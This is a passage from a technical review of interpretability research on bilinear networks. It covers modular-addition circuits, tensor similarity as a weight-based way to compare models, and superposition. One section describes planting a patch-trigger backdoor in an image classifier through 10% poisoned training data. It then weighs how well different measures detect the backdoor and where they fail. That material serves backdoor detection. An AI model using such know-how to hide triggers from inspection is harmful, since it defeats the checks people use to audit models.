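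Unlike the street-number model, this network has biases and normalisation layers, so it isn't exactly the toy model. The biases in the bilinear layer don't change what it can compute. Every input has exactly one 1 in its first half, so adding a constant to all the weights on that half has the same effect as a bias. Normalising the input would be equally harmless, since every input has the same length. Normalising the layer's output would matter more, because the logits would no longer be exactly quadratic.

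The run is also limited evidence for the algorithm, because it covers a single model and the paper shows that model's frequencies without reporting what happens when they are removed one at a time. About half of the pairwise weights for each answer link two possible values of the same input number. A valid input has only one value for each number, so these weights never affect the task, but tensor similarity still counts them. Some of the change it measures after the jump could therefore be irrelevant to addition. The plot of frequencies is better evidence that the mechanism kept changing.

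### The same frequencies in a ReLU transformer

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues based their experiment on the work of Nanda and colleagues, who analysed a one-layer transformer with a standard ReLU feed-forward layer on the same task. The two setups differ in several other ways.

| | Bilinear network, 2026 | ReLU transformer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 64 | 512 |
| Attention | None | Four heads |
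| Share of pairs used for training | 60% | 30% |
| Weight decay | 0.06 | 1 |
| Training steps | 100,000, with 512 pairs each | 40,000, with all training pairs each |
| Normalisation layers | Yes | No |

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer also represents a and b as sines and cosines, combines them into sines and cosines of a + b, and scores each c by cos ω(a+b−c). A weighted sum of these scores at the five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, products and squares of sines and cosines at a single frequency explain more than 85% of the neuron's variance. Replacing those neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

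Removing any one of the five frequencies from the transformer's logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Four more transformers trained from different random starting points each used three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. These results are much stronger evidence for the algorithm than anything reported for the bilinear network.

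However, the ReLU layer does only some of the multiplication in this transformer. An attention head multiplies the content it moves by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads form products of waves this way, before the ReLU layer runs. The toy model has no attention, so its bilinear layer has to form every product.

Researchers used the finished algorithm to follow its development during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the transformer memorised the training pairs. It then gradually came to rely on the algorithm's frequencies until about pass 9,400, with no visible improvement on the test set. Test performance improved suddenly only in the next stage, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls grokking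 the most complete demonstration of this kind of tracking. It also notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the final model and then apply them to copies saved earlier in training.

In the transformer, most of the mechanism was in place before the jump, whereas the bilinear network's frequencies were still changing long afterwards. The bilinear layer could have slowed the final stage, but so could the much weaker weight decay. Weight decay's role in grokking seems to depend on the setup. Nanda and colleagues' transformers didn't generalise without some form of regularisation, but *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports grokking in a simpler network trained with plain gradient descent and no regularisation.

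### Squares in place of products

Gromov's network has one hidden layer, whose activation function squares each neuron's input. This layer is therefore a bilinear layer in which L and R are the same matrix, which makes the network the most similar to the toy model in this literature.

If a neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the result, its output includes the wanted wave in a + b, but also unwanted waves in 2a, 2b and a − b and a constant. Gromov wrote down weights that suppress the unwanted terms by giving each neuron's waves different starting points, or phases. The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, so the waves in a + b line up across neurons and reinforce each other. The input phases are otherwise random, so the other terms mostly cancel, and the cancellation improves as the layer gets wider.

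The four-unit construction avoids these extra terms because each unit takes one factor from a and the other from b. A network of squares can also be exact if it computes each product as a difference of two squares, which takes eight units per frequency.

In Gromov's trained networks, the weights are close to single waves, and the output phases are close to the sum of the input phases. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this is too little evidence that the networks follow his formula. They say the evidence shows only that each neuron has one main frequency, which overlooks his results on phases. Their objection is still reasonable, because finding a pattern in the weights doesn't show that the network depends on it. Nanda and colleagues' removal tests address this point.

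Gromov also found that the same weights work with ReLU in place of the square, although the network has to be wider to reach 100% accuracy. The product therefore isn't essential to the algorithm. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) uses the quadratic version to study training, by treating modular addition as a tensor factorisation problem.

### How ReLU units approximate the product

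*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that transformers can learn a second method, which it called the pizza algorithm, in contrast to the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. The clock algorithm multiplies waves in a by waves in b. The pizza algorithm first averages the two points on the circle:

½(cos ωa + cos ωb) = cos ½ω(a−b) · cos ½ω(a+b)

The same holds for the sines. The average has half the required angle, ½ω(a+b), so the feed-forward layer has to double it. Doubling requires something like an absolute value, which ReLU units provide easily.

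Earlier work had confirmed this doubling by running the layer on every possible input, but Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer does it. They studied transformers for p = 59 whose attention always gives a and b equal weight. A ReLU neuron with phase φ receives a multiple of cos(½ω(a+b) + φ), and its weight on answer c is proportional to cos(ωc + 2φ). If there were a neuron for every possible phase, their combined output would be

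∫ ReLU[cos(½ω(a+b) + φ)] cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos ω(a+b−c)

where φ runs over a full circle. This works because cutting off the negative half of a wave creates a component with twice the frequency, and the output weights select that component. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum, like rectangles under a curve. In the main model, the output phases are almost exactly twice the input phases, as the formula requires, and the phases are spread roughly evenly. Yip and colleagues confirmed their results on another 150 transformers and used the formula to limit the layer's possible error without testing every pair of numbers.

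A bilinear layer needs four units per frequency to compute exactly what a ReLU layer approximates with dozens. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the 433 neurons average about 87 per frequency. The bilinear layer is also simpler to analyze, because it requires only a basic trigonometric identity, while a ReLU layer requires an integral and a bound on its error.

The pizza algorithm is also weak when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because its scores are multiplied by the absolute value of cos ½ω(a−b), which is then close to zero. Other frequencies can compensate, and Yip and colleagues found that their transformers also use a secondary frequency, twice each main one, to do so.

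The bilinear construction avoids this factor partly because it receives a and b as separate inputs. If attention had already added the two numbers' waves together, a bilinear layer would compute

(cos ωa + cos ωb)² − (sin ωa + sin ωb)² = 2cos ω(a+b) + cos 2ωa + cos 2ωb

The last two terms each depend on only one of the numbers. A skip connection or suitable biases could subtract them exactly, but the purely quadratic toy model would need extra hidden units that receive a constant. The simple four-unit solution therefore applies to a transformer only if attention keeps the two numbers in separate directions.

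### Disagreements about the number of frequencies

McCracken and colleagues dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate. They call this an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Their experiments cover ordinary feed-forward networks as well as transformers with one to four layers.

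This explains why such different networks end up with similar weights, but it does so by leaving out how each network forms its products. McCracken and colleagues accept that the low-level circuits can be very different. Their result supports using a bilinear model to study which frequencies a network combines and why it needs several, but not treating the bilinear layer's multiplication as a description of what ReLU neurons do.

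They also found that the number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn nearly all the available frequencies, but adding a trainable embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number. The 2026 bilinear network received one-hot inputs directly, so its frequencies may not be typical of a model with a separate embedding.

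In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared bilinear and standard networks, all with trainable embeddings, on addition modulo 97. They used entropy to measure how evenly each network's logits spread over the possible frequencies, with higher entropy meaning a more even spread. The bilinear networks scored about 3.5 and the ReLU networks below 2, while a perfectly even spread would score 4.57. Nema and colleagues conclude that the bilinear networks found the true structure and that the ReLU networks memorised a few isolated frequencies.

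The low score is weak evidence of memorisation. A network that uses m frequencies equally has an entropy of ln(2m), which is 2.3 for five frequencies and 1.8 for three. The ReLU networks' scores are consistent with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in transformers that generalised perfectly. In those transformers, memorised answers were spread across many frequencies, which would give a high entropy.

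The bilinear score may mostly reflect the size of the model. Each frequency needs two embedding dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so a 32-dimensional embedding can hold 16 frequencies. Sixteen equal frequencies give an entropy of 3.47, almost exactly the reported value. The bilinear networks seem to have used as many frequencies as they could hold. This distinguishes them from the ReLU networks but doesn't show that they learned addition better.

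The comparison also favours the bilinear networks because they multiply a linear map of a by a linear map of b, as in the four-unit construction, while the ReLU networks receive both numbers joined together and have to learn which parts to combine. The SwiGLU networks also receive the joined input, so comparing them with the ReLU networks is fairer. In a repeat with p = 113, Nema and colleagues report that the SwiGLU networks had widely spread frequencies, like the bilinear ones. On this task, SwiGLU's frequencies are therefore more like a bilinear layer's than a ReLU layer's, although nobody appears to have worked out how its units form the products.

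## Comparing trained models through their weights

Tensor similarity measures how nearly two networks compute the same function, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used it to follow the modular-addition network during training. Researchers could use such a measure to check whether further training has changed a model in ways that its test accuracy doesn't reveal.

### Outputs and raw weights

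Most existing measures compare two networks by running both on the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures, divides them into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare the activations of intermediate layers. The survey notes that each kind gives only a partial view. Both also depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and another computes x₁x₂ + x₃², where x₃ is the brightness of a corner pixel that is black (x₃ = 0) in every available image. The two networks agree on all of these images but differ on any image where that pixel isn't black.

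Comparing the weights directly requires no images, but the result is affected by changes that leave the function the same, such as swapping a hidden unit's row in L with its row in R.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues require that a measure use only the weights, ignore harmless changes, and be practical for large networks. Comparing outputs fails the first requirement, and comparing raw weights fails the second. Listing every coefficient of both functions would meet the first two but not the third, because the list is far too long for a deep network.

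### The definition for one layer

For the toy model, tensor similarity starts from the symmetric interaction matrices, one for each answer. Let A and B be the stacks of these matrices for two networks. The inner product ⟨A,B⟩ multiplies each entry of A by the matching entry of B and adds up the results:

⟨A,B⟩ = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ AₖᵢⱼBₖᵢⱼ

Tensor similarity divides this by the sizes of the two stacks, as ordinary cosine similarity does for vectors:

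similarity = ⟨A,B⟩ / √(⟨A,A⟩⟨B,B⟩)

The similarity is 1 exactly when one stack is a positive multiple of the other, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each quadratic function has only one symmetric matrix, so a similarity of 1 means the two networks compute the same function on every input, up to a positive factor. Comparing the networks on a finite set of test images cannot guarantee this without further assumptions.

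Two networks with a similarity of 1 can differ in confidence, because multiplying a network's logits by a positive factor doesn't change the similarity. If one network's logits are always twice the other's, both choose the same answers, but the first is more confident in them.

The measure can also be too strict, because adding the same quadratic function to all ten logits lowers the similarity without changing any probability. Subtracting the average of the ten matrices from each one, as is done for eigenvectors, would prevent this.

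### Averages over random inputs

The plain inner product compares coefficients, but it isn't immediately clear what a similarity of, say, 0.6 means for the outputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give a second version with a direct interpretation. Suppose each input is an independent random number from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For one bilinear layer without biases, the average product of the two networks' outputs is

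E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2⟨A,B⟩ + tr(A)tr(B)

Here A and B are the symmetric matrices for a single answer, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With several answers, the right-hand side is summed over them.

The formula follows from Isserlis's theorem, which reduces the average of a product of Gaussian variables to averages over pairs. Multiplying out the left-hand side gives terms of the form AᵢⱼBₖₗ times the average of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ. These four variables can be split into two pairs in three ways, and a split contributes 1 if the variables in each pair are the same and 0 otherwise. Pairing xᵢ with xⱼ and xₖ with xₗ produces the product of the traces. Each of the other two splits pairs A's indices with B's and produces ⟨A,B⟩.

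Normalizing by the corresponding averages for each network with itself gives the Gaussian version of tensor similarity. It equals the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs over infinitely many random inputs, but computing it requires no sampling.

| Functions compared | Plain version | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² and 3x₁² | 1 | 1 |
| x₁² and x₂² | 0 | 1/3 |
| x₁x₂ and x₁² | 0 | 0 |
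| x₁² − x₂² and x₁² | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| x₁² + … + x₅₀² and x₅₁² + … + x₁₀₀² | 0 | 0.96 |

The matrices for x₁² and x₂² each have a single 1 on the diagonal, in different places, so ⟨A,B⟩ and the plain similarity are both 0. Each matrix has trace 1, so the Gaussian formula gives 0 + 1 = 1 for the two functions together and 2 + 1 = 3 for each with itself, making the Gaussian similarity 1/3. This similarity is positive, even though the functions depend on different inputs, because neither function is ever negative.

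This agreement can be misleadingly large, as the last row shows. The two functions share no inputs, but each is a sum of 50 squares, so its value stays close to 50. The Gaussian version mostly measures this shared average. In this case, a researcher asking whether two networks use the same pixels would learn more from the plain version.

### Avoiding the full tensor

For one layer, all the coefficients can be written out, but their number grows rapidly with depth. With two bilinear layers and a 1,024-pixel image, each digit's score is a degree-four polynomial whose full coefficient array has about 1.1 trillion entries. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the two networks' inner product one layer at a time, without building this array.

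At each stage, the method keeps only a matrix G, which holds the inner product of every internal coordinate of one network with every internal coordinate of the other. For the raw inputs, G is the identity matrix, because each input matches itself and no other. The embeddings turn G into E_A G E_Bᵀ, where the subscripts mark the two networks. A bilinear layer then requires four matrix products and two elementwise ones:

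S = (L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)

The new G is D_A S D_Bᵀ. A deeper network repeats this step for every layer. After the unembedding, the trace of the last matrix gives the inner product. (For one layer it is twice the inner product defined above, but the factor cancels in the similarity.)

Because of the second term in S, the result does not depend on which map is called L and which R. For a hidden unit with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a copy with the rows swapped, the first term is 0 × 0 and the second is 2 × 2, for a total of 4. Comparing either unit with itself also gives 4, so the similarity between the two is 1, although their raw weights have a cosine similarity of 0.

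Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, had used the same kind of matrix, a Gram matrix, to compress a network with three bilinear layers. They compared the network with itself to find which internal directions matter for the final output, and could remove about 70% of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy. When they decomposed each layer separately, the connection after the embedding seemed to use about 83 dimensions, but analyzing the whole network reduced this to about two. Comparing networks layer by layer could be misleading in the same way, because it would give weight to directions that later layers ignore.

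The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. A similarity of 1 still proves that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a low value doesn't prove that their functions differ. The recursion accounts for swaps within each layer, but not for every way of rearranging a polynomial across layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such rearrangements, because including them would require the full array. Suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both compute x₁²x₂², but each inner product between their first-layer outputs is 0, so the plain tensor similarity is also 0. The Gaussian version would correctly give 1 here, but calculating it exactly requires averages of products of four first-layer outputs, and the recursion stores only products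 of two.

### What the bilinear layer adds

Some of this is also possible with ReLU. If two ReLU neurons without biases have weight vectors l and l′ at an angle θ, a known formula gives the average product of their outputs over Gaussian inputs:

|l||l′|(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ) / 2π

Adding up these averages over all pairs of neurons, weighted by the entries of the output matrices, gives an exact Gaussian similarity for two networks with one hidden ReLU layer. It depends only on the weights and doesn't change when neurons are reordered or rescaled. For networks as shallow as the toy model, the need to compare models through their weights alone is therefore not in itself a reason to give up ReLU.

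The formula doesn't extend to deeper networks, because the outputs of the first ReLU layer are no longer Gaussian. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tackled the simpler problem of estimating a single network's average output. They approximate the distribution of activations at each layer by its mean, its covariances and a limited number of higher-order corrections. For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than running random inputs through the network. Its results are still approximate, and the networks had random weights rather than trained ones. A bilinear network of the same depth is a polynomial, so its averages over Gaussian inputs have exact formulas, though evaluating them can take a lot of computation.

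### Removing and restoring a digit

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity on the street-number network by making changes whose effects they knew in advance. They trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, then added 5 to 9 one at a time. They continued training on all ten digits as a control, then removed 9 from the training images and finally restored it. Neural networks often lose an ability when training no longer exercises it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

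Each stage lasted 20 passes through the data and reached 83–85% validation accuracy. The bilinear layer is essential to this accuracy; Dooms and colleagues report that a linear model reaches only 23% on the same dataset.

The researchers compared checkpoints from all the stages. Tensor similarity separated the stages that included the digit 9 from those that didn't. The network after the removal of 9 was closer to the network that had never been trained on a 9 than to its immediate predecessor. This pattern was much less clear when the researchers compared raw weights or applied centred kernel alignment (CKA) to the logits. CKA is a common measure of whether two networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

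Tensor similarity can also compare the interaction matrices for a single digit, called slices. The slices for 9 fell into two groups with almost no similarity between them. One group came from checkpoints before 9 was added and after it was removed, and the other came from the stages with 9. Removing 9 hardly changed the slices for the other digits.

The network has a consistent slice for 9 even when it has never been trained on images of that digit, probably because 9 is then never the right answer, so training pushes its score down for every image. When 9 disappears from the data, the network returns to this function.

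As a further test, the researchers trained a second network from different random weights and on a different part of the dataset, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten. They subtracted the earlier coefficients from the later ones to get an array representing what changed when the network learned 9, then measured how similar this array was to each checkpoint of the original run. The similarity fell when the original network forgot 9 and recovered when 9 returned. This is better evidence for the method than the comparisons within one run, because the raw weights of separately trained networks have no common order.

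The experiment confirms that tensor similarity detects a known change and attributes it to the correct output. Testing the network on a few images of a 9 would be enough to reveal this change without the method.

### A planted trigger

A backdoor is a more demanding test, because the network behaves normally until it receives a special input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues continued training a street-number network on data in which 10% of the images had a small patch in the upper right corner and the label 9. The network then labeled 96% of images with the patch as 9. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 85% for the training set and 81% for the test set, so ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the trigger.

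They measured how clearly each method separates checkpoints from before and after the change. Their score is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period minus the average between checkpoints from different periods. A score of zero means no separation.

| What is compared | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on unaltered images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
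| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for 9 | 0.43 |

Outputs on triggered images give the clearest separation, but an investigator who can produce those images already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity does best among the measures that don't require knowing the trigger. It can detect the change because it gives the corner pixels the same importance as all the others, however rarely they matter in ordinary images. In the example with x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₃², outputs on images with a black corner have a similarity of 1, but the plain tensor similarity is 0.58.

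An investigator wouldn't know in advance that the trigger leads to 9, which makes the score for the 9 slice less useful. But with only ten answers, it is easy to calculate all the slices and look for the largest change. The slice for 4 also changed, perhaps because a 4 resembles a 9.

The advantage over raw weights, 0.24 against 0.15, is fairly small. All the checkpoints came from one training run, in which hidden units keep their positions, and this made raw weights easier to compare. The scores also can't distinguish a planted trigger from another change of the same size. That would require a comparison with a network given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images.

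The method also needs a trusted earlier version of the network. Someone who downloads a model that already contains a backdoor doesn't have one. A clean network trained separately could be used instead, but the two networks would differ in many harmless ways, and those differences might hide the trigger.

### Gaussian inputs and real data

A similarity averaged over Gaussian noise might be a poor guide to behaviour on real images because, unlike noise, photographs have neighbouring pixels of similar brightness and some regions that rarely vary. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this concern with small bilinear networks that receive four numbers and must identify the position of the second-highest. They used nine ways of generating the numbers and trained five networks for each. They compared tensor similarity with the cosine similarity of the outputs for pairs drawn from 14 checkpoints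 of these networks.

The correlation between the two measures was highest for Gaussian inputs and exceeded 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one with correlated inputs. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which three numbers were Gaussian and the fourth was always −10. The fourth number is almost never the second-highest, so the networks learn never to choose it. As a result, many of their weights have no effect on the output, but tensor similarity still counts them.

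Most of these networks hadn't learned the task. Accuracy was above 90% for only three distributions, about 50% for five and 39% for the remaining one. A purely quadratic network gives the same answer for x and −x, but the second-highest number in x becomes the third-highest in −x. The network can be right on at most one of the two, which limits its accuracy to 50% when both are equally likely. The paper also applies this explanation to the distribution with 39% accuracy, but as described, that distribution isn't symmetric about zero. Three quarters of its numbers are zeros, so ties for second place are a more likely cause. The correlations still show whether the two measures agree, but mostly for networks that had learned only a partial solution.

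The test resolves the objection only for inputs that resemble its eight successful cases, and real data may be more like the exception. Street-number images have 1,024 pixels instead of four numbers, and many combinations of brightness values never occur. Modular addition is an extreme case because about half of the pairwise weights can never affect an answer.

An analyst can adapt the measure to a dataset by replacing the identity matrix at the start of the recursion with the covariance matrix of the real inputs, which records how much each input varies and which inputs vary together. But this would make the measure much less useful for finding backdoors. If x₃ is always zero in the available data, its variance is zero, and x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₃² again have a similarity of 1. A difference on unusual inputs is a useful warning if such inputs could ever reach the network; otherwise it is an error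 of the measure.

### Detecting a change and explaining it

Tensor similarity can show that a network has changed, and its slices can show which answers are affected, but neither shows which pixels or hidden units are responsible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that their experiments demonstrate detection more thoroughly than attribution.

Eigenvectors could provide part of the missing explanation for the toy model. An analyst can subtract the interaction matrix for 9 before the backdoor from the one after it, then decompose the difference into eigenvectors, each of which is a pattern of pixels. In the three-pixel example, the difference is x₃², and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue consists of the corner pixel alone. In a real network, the difference would also include any other changes from the extra training, and the trigger might be spread over several eigenvectors.

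Two networks with perfect tensor similarity can still reach their answers in different ways. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies this problem in deep networks made only of linear layers. The weights and internal representations of these networks can change continuously without changing the output, and solutions with the same output can differ in their sensitivity to noise. Tensor similarity is designed not to depend on such differences. It equals 1 for two networks that compute x₁x₂, even if one uses a single product and the other uses a difference of two squares.

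*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to compare mechanisms more directly. One interpretation can correspond to many different circuits, so the paper treats two interpretations as equivalent if their sets of possible implementations are equivalent. This method addresses whether interpretations are equivalent, which tensor similarity does not, but it requires researchers to have interpretations to compare.

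In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with quadratic features on the activations of a small Qwen 3.5 language model, then compared the autoencoders using only their weights. For autoencoders with similar sparsity settings, agreement was above 90% on the overall structure they captured but only 15–50% on their individual features. Two analysts could therefore start from nearly the same function and still explain it with different lists of features.

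## More features than dimensions: interference in small feed-forward models

The experiments in the previous sections hardly test the toy model on superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. The street-number network does compress 1,024 pixels into 128 dimensions, but most pixels of a photograph are nonzero at once, and the network has only ten classes to distinguish. A language model has to represent thousands of features, with only a few present in any passage. The toy model can also store sparse features in superposition, but a bilinear layer handles the resulting interference differently from a layer with a threshold.

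### Two overlapping features

Suppose two features have directions p and q of length 1, their dot product is 0.1, and a hidden unit has to detect p. If the input contains p with strength a and q with strength b, its dot product with p is a + 0.1b. A bilinear unit whose rows of L and R both equal p squares this number. A ReLU neuron whose weights equal p and whose bias is −0.1 subtracts 0.1 from it and replaces any negative result with zero.

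| Features present | Dot product with p | Bilinear unit | ReLU neuron with bias −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only q | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Only p | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1 |

Squaring shrinks the false reading from 0.1 to 0.01 when only feature b is present, but roughly doubles the error when both features are present, from 0.1 to 0.21. Most of that error comes from the 0.2ab term in (a + 0.1b)² = a² + 0.2ab + 0.01b², which is an unwanted interaction between the two features.

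The ReLU neuron removes the false reading. Its output still depends on q when p is present, but a second neuron with a bias of −1 can correct this. If z is the dot product, ReLU(z − 0.1) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0.9 whenever p is present and 0 otherwise.

With only these two features, the bilinear unit could avoid the problem. The vector (p − 0.1q)/0.99 has a dot product of 1 with p and 0 with q, so a unit that reads along this vector outputs a² without interference. Superposition generally rules this out because, with more features than dimensions, no direction is perpendicular to all the other features.

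### Storing many sparse features

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the interference from k active features with random directions in d dimensions at about √(k/d). With 10 active features and 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.1. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.4 would therefore output zero for nearly every absent feature, but would also weaken the features that are present.

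The squared readings of absent features are small, but they are all positive, so they add up. If a logit sums the squared readings of 1,000 absent features, they contribute about 10, ten times as much as one present feature. Other units can subtract the average, but not the variation from input to input, which would be about 0.45 if the readings were independent.

The best-known small model of storage in superposition uses a ReLU. Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and colleagues introduced it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector Wx and then tries to reconstruct the list:

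x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The main model in "Toy Models of Superposition" has no hidden feed-forward layer and uses a ReLU only to reduce errors in the reconstruction. In one experiment, the network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When they were sparse, it stored additional features, with some interference between them.

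Five features in a plane can form a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. The next table shows the network's readout for this arrangement, with the features in order around the pentagon and a bias of −0.31.

| Features present | Dot products with the five directions | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| First and third | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

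When one feature is present, the network outputs the correct feature, but at too low a value. When the first and third are present together, it misses both and outputs the second instead. The arrangement helps only if such combinations are rare, which is why the network uses it for sparse features.

Squaring the dot products would give a wrong result even in the first row, because −0.81 becomes 0.65. But a bilinear layer can compute more than the square of one dot product, and with a skip connection it can do much better. Let x be the coordinate along the first feature's direction and y the coordinate perpendicular to it. The function 0.6x² − 0.2y² + 0.4x equals 1 for the first feature and 0 for each of the other four. Because it relies on cancellation rather than a threshold, it is exact only for single features at full strength. At half strength it gives 0.35 for the first feature, 0.03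 for its two neighbours and −0.08 for the other two.

The number of coefficients in a quadratic function limits how many single features a bilinear layer can separate exactly. With d coordinates and no constant, the function has d(d+1)/2 quadratic coefficients and d linear ones, which makes 5 for two dimensions and 8,384 for 128. The hidden width can lower this limit. In a street-number network with 256 hidden units and an added skip connection, every logit is a weighted sum of 256 products and 128 linear terms, so the limit is 384. A bilinear layer can therefore use superposition, but, like a ReLU layer, it needs sparse inputs to do so. Its errors don't disappear below a cut-off.

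Sharkey suggested, but didn't run, an experiment to measure how much a bilinear network depends on superposition. It would penalise the size of one of the two linear maps during training and add 1 to each of that map's outputs, which would keep the layer close to linear. Varying the strength of the penalty would control how much superposition the layer can use.

### Computing with features in superposition

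A feed-forward layer also has to build new features from the ones it receives. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, using a task they call universal AND. The input specifies which of m features are present, and the layer has to compute whether both features in each pair are present. For each pair, some weighted sum of the hidden neurons must give the right answer, 0 or 1, to within a small error on every input with at most s features present.

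The obvious solution uses one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair of features, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it is active only when at least two of its features are present. To check whether features 1 and 2 are both present, one averages all the neurons connected to both.

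Suppose 20 neurons are connected to both features, and one of these is also connected to feature 7. If features 1 and 7 are present but 2 is not, that neuron wrongly outputs 1, but the average is only 0.05. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on the number of present features, the width then needs to grow only like a power of log m. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the paper's theorem gives a width of about √m, up to logarithmic factors. (The abstract gives m^(2/3) instead, which is also the exponent in the paper's theorem for deep networks.)

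These results describe growth rates and don't give sizes for a practical network. In the proof, a neuron connects to each feature with probability (log m)²/√d, where m is the number of features and d is the number of neurons. For 1,000 features, this is below 1 only if the layer has more than about 2,300 neurons, which is still far fewer than 499,500.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that ReLU layers with random weights make the pairwise ANDs readable without any training. Finding a concept in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The proof for inputs in superposition adapts an argument about neurons that square their input, which makes it directly relevant to bilinear layers. To read off the AND of two features, one weights each neuron by the product of the inputs it would receive from each feature alone. If the features have directions φ₁ and φ₂ and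 the layer receives the vector v, Isserlis's theorem gives the average over many random neurons. Half of that average is

(φ₁·v)(φ₂·v) + ½(φ₁·φ₂)|v|²

A single bilinear unit with rows φ₁ and φ₂ computes the first term. The second term is an additional error that disappears if the two directions are perpendicular. A bilinear layer can therefore compute ANDs in superposition, but imperfectly. With an overlap of 0.1, the unit gives 1.21 when both features are present and 0.1 when only one is.

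An earlier model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) also used quadratic neurons to approximate polynomials of degree two, with fewer neurons than an exact calculation would need. According to Hänni and colleagues, the model assumed that some features matter less than others, and its inputs weren't in superposition.

Errors become more serious when one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that reduce error, which lets a network of width d imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5. To reduce small errors in both directions, a function must be flat near 0 and near 1. A non-constant quadratic function cannot do this, because its slope is zero at only one point. Squaring, for example, reduces an error near 0 but doubles one near 1.

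Two bilinear layers can compute 3z² − 2z³, which is flat at 0 and 1. It turns 0.1 into 0.028 and 1.1 into 0.968, which cuts each error to about a third. A deep bilinear network could in principle reduce errors in its features this way, but the calculation covers only one feature. It doesn't show that a network could do the same for thousands of overlapping features with a limited number of hidden units, or that training would find such a solution.

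The toy model has only one bilinear layer, so its errors don't feed into another. Taking the highest logit acts as a threshold at the end, so the model can give the right answer despite considerable interference. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a deep bilinear network would perform under interference.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that computing m′ output features requires at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise logical operations. Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a vector needs for a separate threshold unit to read each pairwise AND from it. When k of m features are active and k is much smaller than m, it needs between about 2k log m and 16k log m. The lower figure requires a well-chosen threshold and a high probability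 that every answer is right. The higher one uses a threshold halfway between the true and false cases and requires the average number of errors to approach zero. Li and colleagues' counts assume a threshold, so they don't apply to the outputs of a bilinear layer.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

The constructions above show that suitable weights exist, but researchers also want small networks that learn to compute in superposition through training. These networks would be useful for testing parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into simple components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) designed such a network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*.

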